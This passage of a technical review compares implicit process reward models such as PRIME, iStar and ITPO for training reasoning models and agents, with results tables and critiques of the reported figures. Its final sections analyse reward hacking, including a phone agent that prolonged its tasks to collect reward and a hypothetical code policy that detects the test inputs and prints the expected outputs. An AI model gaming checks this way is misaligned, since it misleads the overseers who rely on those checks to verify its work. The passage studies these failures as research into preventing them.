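−[l log σ(v_t − m) + (1 − l) log(1 − σ(v_t + m))],

where l is again the label of the complete response. The margin m, set to 5, pushes prefixes of right responses well above zero and prefixes of wrong ones well below. In effect this is Math-Shepherd's soft label with a single continuation, the one that the model actually wrote. Such labels are noisy. If a ticket solution makes the mistake in step 2 and corrects it later, the prefix ending in the mistake gets a 1.

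Gao and colleagues compared this prefix-trained model with an implicit PRM trained with the CE loss. Best-of-N here averages results on two mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | Best-of-N, implicit (%) | Best-of-N, prefix-trained (%) | F1, implicit | F1, prefix-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.1 | 28.1 | 25.4 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.4 | 8.6 | 27.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.3 | 20.7 | 30.0 | 38.3 |
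| Qwen3-8B | 46.7 | 46.8 | 42.2 | 45.6 |

Prefix training improved error location for all four models and barely changed best-of-N results for all but the smallest. This would be expected if ordinary outcome training gets the total reward about right but divides it badly among the steps. Error location improved by only 3.4 points on the largest model, so the problem may matter less for stronger models, though four models from two families are too few to establish a trend.

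The comparison has other weaknesses. The training responses followed a fixed format with labelled actions such as "assess" and "verify", but the solutions in ProcessBench do not, so some of the implicit PRM's poor performance may come from the unfamiliar format rather than the division of credit. The new method also differs in its margin, its β (10 instead of 0.05) and its division by length. Qwen3-0.6B still reached 37.0 without a margin, so the margin is not decisive.

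The results also depend on how each step is scored. Earlier tests used the running total up to the end of the step. When Gao and colleagues used only the step's own tokens, the small Qwen model's F1 rose from 23.8 to 25.4 for the implicit PRM and from 32.1 to 39.1 for the prefix-trained one.

Their most telling experiment kept the data and model the same and changed only how much weight the loss gave to different prefixes. On Qwen3-0.6B, extra weight on early prefixes raised F1 from 39.1 to 40.1 but lowered best-of-N accuracy on MATH-500 from 45.2 to 43.1. Extra weight on late prefixes lowered F1 to 37.2 and raised best-of-N accuracy to 46.5. At least here, getting better at one task meant getting worse at the other.

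Even after prefix training, the reward of a single token contains little information. Gao and colleagues cut solutions at random points, tried the five most likely next tokens at each, and completed each of the 2,500 resulting branches once. The prefix value predicted success moderately well (an AUC of 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5), but the change in value from the added token had a correlation with success of only 0.02. The low correlation is unsurprising, because one completion per branch is a noisy test and few single tokens determine whether a solution succeeds.

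### Sensitivity to wording

Razin and colleagues found that implicit reward models rely on exact tokens, which is another reason for caution, although they tested complete responses and not steps. In a controlled experiment, they trained implicit and ordinary reward models to prefer four hand-written replies that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both kinds of model ranked these replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the ordinary models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only 2 percent of the time, far worse than guessing.

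The cause is how a language model assigns probability. An ordinary reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the text, which is similar for a sentence and its paraphrase. To give a higher score, an implicit reward model has to make particular tokens more likely, and the probabilities at each position add up to 1. Making one way of agreeing more likely can therefore make another that would fit there less likely.

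With realistic data the effect was smaller but still large. After training on mathematics, both kinds of model ranked about 97 percent of new pairs from the same dataset correctly. On a second mathematics dataset, the ordinary models ranked 99 percent correctly and the implicit ones 52 percent, which is close to guessing. The implicit models did somewhat better when trained on general chat and tested on mathematics and code, with 72 percent correct against 62 percent for the ordinary models. When trained on mathematics and tested on chat and code, both kinds were near 50 percent.

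The original experiment gives some evidence that what an implicit PRM learns is not tied entirely to the phrasing of the model it was trained on. Yuan and colleagues trained on responses from one Llama model, and their DPO version still raised Mistral's accuracy from 9.6 to 28.8 percent when choosing among 64 responses. But none of these studies tested whether an implicit PRM gives the same score to a valid step in two different wordings, which someone using the scores to check reasoning would need to know.

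### Right answers from wrong steps

Solutions with a right answer and a faulty step matter most for overseeing a model's reasoning, because checking the answer won't reveal the fault. ProcessBench contains 521 of them, including 259 from Omni-MATH, its hardest source. Zhang and colleagues report how often PRMs found the faulty step in those 259. The EurusPRMs found it in about 20 percent. They also flagged errors in at least three-quarters of the flawless Omni-MATH solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B found the faulty step in 1 percent after training on Math-Shepherd's data and in 28 percent after training on human labels. The best PRM, with 72 billion parameters, found it in 65 percent.

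More outcome data won't fix this, because outcome training labels a solution as right whenever its final answer is right, even if some steps are wrong. Suppose a solution to the ticket problem says that a discounted ticket costs 39.50 dollars and then that three cost 118.80. Both steps are wrong, since the price is 39.60 and three times 39.50 is 118.50, but the final answer is right. The first mistake lowers the chance of reaching the right answer, and the second restores it. A process reward that perfectly measured the change in that chance would therefore give the second mistake the highest reward in the solution.

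In Zhang and colleagues' terminology, an implicit PRM is a value model. A reviewer can use its scores to identify solutions that are likely to fail, but a high score on a step is not evidence that the step follows from the ones before it.

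## Does the dense reward help train reasoning models?

Scores that often miss the faulty step can still help training, because reinforcement learning averages over many thousands of responses. But the reward model must stay accurate as the policy changes, and a fixed one usually doesn't.

Best-of-N selects from solutions a model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model to write whatever scores well. Suppose a reward model slightly overrates solutions that end with "let me verify this". Best-of-N then makes a few wrong choices, but in reinforcement learning the model being trained learns to add the phrase everywhere, and its output drifts away from the reward model's training data. The score rises without the solutions getting better, which is called reward hacking.

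Cui and colleagues trained an implicit PRM in advance (EurusPRM), froze it, and measured how well it distinguished right responses from wrong ones as the policy trained. Its accuracy started high and then fell. Developers can update an implicit PRM on every batch with little extra work, because the training run has already checked the answers.

### One iteration of PRIME

PRIME starts with three copies of one fine-tuned language model: the policy π_θ, the reward model π_φ and the reference model π_ref. Each iteration then goes as follows:

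1. The policy writes four responses to each of 256 problems.
2. A program checks them. A mathematical answer gets 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 if not, while code gets the share of tests it passes. Call this outcome reward r_o(y).
3. A filter drops problems that the policy solves too often or too rarely.
4. π_φ and π_ref each process the remaining responses once, which gives every token its log-ratio reward ρ.
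5. The CE loss updates π_φ on the same responses and outcomes.
6. The token rewards and outcome rewards are combined into an advantage for each token.
7. The policy is updated with the loss from PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how far one update can move a token's probability.

In the first iteration, π_φ and π_ref are identical, so every token reward is 0 and PRIME is the same as training on outcomes alone. Step 4 scores the responses with the PRM before step 5 updates it. Rescoring them after the update made the PRM more accurate but barely changed the policy's training reward.

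For token t of a response with T tokens, the advantage is

A_t = Σ γ^(s−t) (ρ_s − b_p) + [r_o(y) − b_o],

where the sum runs over s from t to T. The part in square brackets, the outcome part, is the sparse-reward advantage r − b. Its baseline b_o is the average outcome of the other responses to the problem. If two of four responses are right, each right one gets 1 − 1/3 = +0.67 and each wrong one −0.67. This way of setting the baseline is called RLOO (for "leave one out").

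The process part is the sum of the rewards for token t and every later token, each minus b_p, the average token reward in the other responses. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards.

The process part also includes later rewards, so it separates good steps from bad ones less sharply than one might expect. As an example, we can use the invented changes in chance from the ticket problem as the rewards, with each step treated as one token, b_p = 0 and γ = 1.

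| Step | Reward | Process part | Outcome part | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | +0.125 | −0.75 | −0.67 | −1.42 |
| 2 (the mistake) | −0.625 | −0.875 | −0.67 | −1.54 |
| 3 (correct multiplication, wrong price) | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.67 | −0.92 |

The correct first step is still penalized almost as much as the mistake, because the mistake came after it. With γ = 0.5, the process parts would be −0.25, −0.75 and −0.25, and these single out the mistake much better.

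### Results

Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base on 230,000 worked solutions and then trained it for 240 steps, with and without the process part. They repeated the comparison with three other ways of computing the advantage. The scores are averages over seven mathematics and coding benchmarks.

| Algorithm | Outcome reward only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |
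| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |

The 36.9 seems to be a misprint, since the seven scores in that row average 38.1. Using that average would cut PRIME's lead with RLOO from 4.1 points to 2.9. The two RLOO runs tied at 20.0 on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. With 16 attempts per problem, PRIME led 17.3 to 15.4.

PRIME's average was 36.8 after 80 steps, 36.5 after 160 and 41.0 after 240, so the size of its lead may depend on the step at which scores are compared. Still, all four algorithms improved, and PRIME kept a lead of 3.7 percent in a run of 800 steps.

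The abstract reports a 15.1 percent improvement, which is the difference between the fine-tuned model's score (28.8) and PRIME's score after 592 steps (43.9). Training with outcome rewards alone gained 8 or 9 of those points in 240 steps.

The gain in speed is larger. PRIME reached the same training reward as outcome-only RLOO in 40 percent of the steps. Each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, an increase of 28 percent (the paper reports 24), mostly because of the PRM update. Overall, PRIME reached that reward in about half the time.

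PRIME also trains much faster than VinePPO, which samples continuations during training. On a model with 1.1 billion parameters, both methods ran for 96 steps and reached similar accuracy (18.8 percent for PRIME and 18.4 percent for VinePPO), but PRIME took 1.2 hours and VinePPO took 13.9 hours.

### Where the gain comes from

With EurusPRM as the reward model, the run that updated it online beat the run that froze it. Both did worse than a run whose PRM started as a copy of the fine-tuned policy, even though EurusPRM had been trained on about 500,000 extra examples. Cui and colleagues suspect that a PRM that starts from the policy and learns only from its responses is less affected by distribution shift. The PRM's size made little difference to a 7-billion-parameter policy, which averaged 32.0, 32.6 and 31.8 with PRMs of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

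Another test compared two uses of the same scores, with γ = 1 and no other baseline:

as a reward: A_t = r_o(y) + ρ_t + … + ρ_T

as a value baseline: A_t = r_o(y) − q_(t−1)

Here q_(t−1) is the running total before token t. The reward version averaged 37.8 and the baseline version 36.6. Cui and colleagues conclude that PRMs work better than value models.

The formulas suggest a different explanation. The rewards from token t onwards add up to r(y) − q_(t−1), so the two versions differ only by r(y), the score of the complete response, which is the same for every token. Both versions therefore distinguish between tokens in the same way, so the first version's advantage comes from adding a learned outcome score to the checked one, not from finer credit assignment.

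This also weakens a theoretical argument in the paper. Cui and colleagues describe the token rewards as potential-based shaping, a way of adding dense rewards that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. The proof requires the potential (here the running total) to end at the same value for every response, but it ends at r(y), which varies. Subtracting r(y) at the end would restore the guarantee but give exactly the baseline version, which did worse. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) also derives dense rewards from outcomes, but does so by rewarding actions that are likely to occur in successful attempts. It proves that a policy optimal for the new reward is also optimal for the original one.

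### A less favourable comparison

Gao and colleagues later compared PRIME with outcome-only GRPO (group relative policy optimization) on four smaller or newer models. GRPO takes each response's outcome, subtracts the average for its group of responses, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with eight attempts per problem.

| Base model | Fine-tuned only | GRPO, outcomes only | PRIME | Gao and colleagues' method |
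|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.6 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.7 | 33.5 | 34.4 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.6 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.3 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 10.3 |

PRIME was slightly ahead on the Qwen models and slightly behind on the Llama models. On the larger Llama model, it did no better than fine-tuning alone. These differences are under a point, and the comparison comes from a paper on a rival method, but the results give little reason to expect the original paper's gains on other models.

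When Gao and colleagues added an ordinary implicit PRM to GRPO on Qwen3-0.6B, the average score fell from 14.5 to 13.3. With their prefix-trained PRM, it rose to 16.3 instead. Their full method also scores likely tokens that the policy did not choose, which raised the average only slightly on that model, to 16.7, and from 36.3 to 37.7 on Qwen3-8B. So better step scores did produce a better policy, at least on the Qwen models.

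Their results also show that online updating can hurt training. When they updated their reward model on each batch without precautions, on Llama-3.2-1B, its accuracy soon fell towards chance and the policy ended up worse than with a frozen reward model. They attribute this to imbalanced batches, since easy problems yield almost only right answers. Giving more weight to the rarer outcome, or adjusting for each problem's difficulty, stabilised the training. PRIME's filter removes some of this imbalance, which may be why Cui and colleagues saw accuracy rise.

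### What outcome rewards already do

The developers of DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model released in January 2025, did not use PRMs in its large-scale training. Cui and colleagues write that DeepSeek had identified obstacles similar to those they found: steps are hard to define, step labels become outdated as the policy changes, and training a separate reward model takes extra resources.

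PRIME avoids most of this, and it scores tokens, so nobody has to divide responses into steps. No 2026 production model is publicly known to use implicit process rewards, but this is weak evidence because developers disclose little about their training rewards. PRIME is easy to try because veRL, an open-source training library, has included it since March 2025.

Outcome rewards may also distinguish between steps. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that GRPO already rewards parts of responses differently when several responses begin with the same tokens. Suppose four of eight solutions to the ticket problem share the same first step, and three of those four end correctly, compared with one of the other four. The average outcome is 0.5, so before division by the standard deviation, each correct response has an advantage of +0.5 and each wrong one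 −0.5. The shared first step receives the advantages of all four responses that contain it, which add up to +1 and average +0.25. That average equals the success rate after this step (0.75) minus the overall rate (0.5). In effect, the responses that share the step serve as Math-Shepherd's sampled continuations.

The proof assumes one policy update per batch and a loss that weights all tokens in the group equally. How much text the responses share also matters. When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six responses had some overlap, and the overlap grew during training. But two responses count as overlapping even if they share only their first token, and after they diverge each gets the plain outcome reward.

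Sullivan and Koller also found a flaw in this hidden process reward. A shared opening counts once for every response that contains it, so if most of those responses fail, GRPO strongly discourages the opening even when it also leads to the best response. Dividing the opening's weight by the number of responses that share it raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on five benchmarks from 48.4 to 55.8 percent in one setting and from 53.9 to 57.4 percent in another. The model had scored 51.8 percent before this training, so part of the first gain only offset the drop caused by GRPO.

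An implicit PRM could in principle also learn from one solution how good a differently worded one is. But log-ratio rewards seem weak at this because they depend so strongly on exact tokens.

### Agents and conversations

Sparse reward is a bigger problem for agents, which may take dozens of actions before anyone can tell whether they succeeded. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method for agents under the name iStar. iStar trains the implicit PRM with DPO on pairs of better and worse attempts, using the previous version of the policy as the reference model. It gives a single reward to each step, which consists of one action and the reasoning before it.

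In WebShop, a simulated online shop, iStar bought the right product in 86.5 percent of tasks, compared with 81.5 for PRIME and 77.4 for outcome-only RLOO. In VisualSokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, it solved 91.7 percent and RLOO 86.3. These are averages of three runs. A separate comparison tested the size of the scored unit, with one run each:

| Reward | WebShop (%) | VisualSokoban (%) |
|---|---|---|
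| Outcome only | 76.6 | 85.9 |
| Outcome and token rewards | 82.0 | 89.1 |
| Outcome and step rewards | 89.1 | 93.0 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to noise, since single-token rewards are erratic and long interactions contain many of them. This is plausible, but the true gap is probably smaller, because the 89.1 result is above iStar's three-run average on WebShop.

They also report higher scores in SOTOPIA, a test of social skills in which a language model rates how well an agent achieved its goals. The scores rose from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16 on a ten-point scale. These are gains of about 2 and 7 percent, not the "14%" and "48%" they report.

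Wang, Chen and colleagues apply the same idea to conversations in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026). Their method, ITPO, adds up the token rewards in each of the model's turns. They tested it with simulated users on mathematics tutoring (500 problems), document writing (500 articles) and medical recommendations (550 cases). They report that it consistently outperformed both outcome-only training and PRIME.

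In one tutoring conversation, the turn in which the model cleared up an ambiguity ranked highest from the twentieth training step on. But token rewards kept fluctuating, and words such as "with" and "please" received high rewards. Wang, Chen and colleagues add that people can interpret turn scores more easily than token scores.

A variant divides the outcome reward R among the turns. If R_k is the implicit reward of turn k, that turn receives

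R × exp(R_k/η) / Σ_j exp(R_j/η),

where the constant η sets how unequal the shares are. The shares always add up to R, so a conversation can't earn more in total by pleasing the reward model.

The theory fits these settings less well. When a model solves a problem alone, its tokens determine everything that follows. In a conversation, a helpful reply from the user can raise the chance of success, but the model's tokens get no separate reward for that increase. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) shows that the log-ratio between a trained model and its reference no longer recovers the exact reward when such random events occur.

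### Reward hacking

Cui and colleagues write that updating the PRM online "fundamentally" mitigates reward hacking. The updates do correct one kind, in which the policy learns to use a phrase that the PRM overrates. If responses with that phrase are wrong, the next update lowers their scores.

The correction works only through final answers, so the labels do little to train the PRM to penalise a useless habit that appears in right and wrong responses alike. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a PRM that rewards plausible-looking steps can train a policy to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

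Adding up rewards also gives a model more ways to exploit them. *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026) describes a phone-operating agent, trained with a different kind of dense reward, that learned to prolong its tasks to collect more reward instead of finishing them. To prevent this, the paper discounts the dense rewards with γ = 1/2 but not the final reward.

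PRIME's baseline could create a similar incentive. If the average token reward b_p is negative, subtracting it makes a filler token's reward of 0 slightly positive, which raises the advantage of every token before it. Updating the PRM wouldn't help, because 0 is the right score for filler. PURE, described in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), uses the lowest process reward in the response instead of a sum, so a few steps with undeservedly high scores can't make up for a bad one.

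The dense reward doesn't help if the policy can fool the answer checker. Cui and colleagues treat matching against known answers as "unhackable". That is reasonable for many mathematics problems if only the final answer matters. But their code reward is the share of tests passed, so a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs would get full marks without solving the problem.

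The PRM would then learn from a false label. The CE loss would raise that program's score, and the token rewards could come to favour the lines that contain the trick. In the next iteration, the checker and the PRM would both reward the policy for the trick, so the policy might learn it faster than from the outcome reward alone. Cui and colleagues didn't test this. Gao and colleagues recommend their method mainly for tasks with objectively verifiable answers, and warn that such training could make reward hacking worse elsewhere. Updating the PRM more often would only keep it in closer agreement with a faulty checker.
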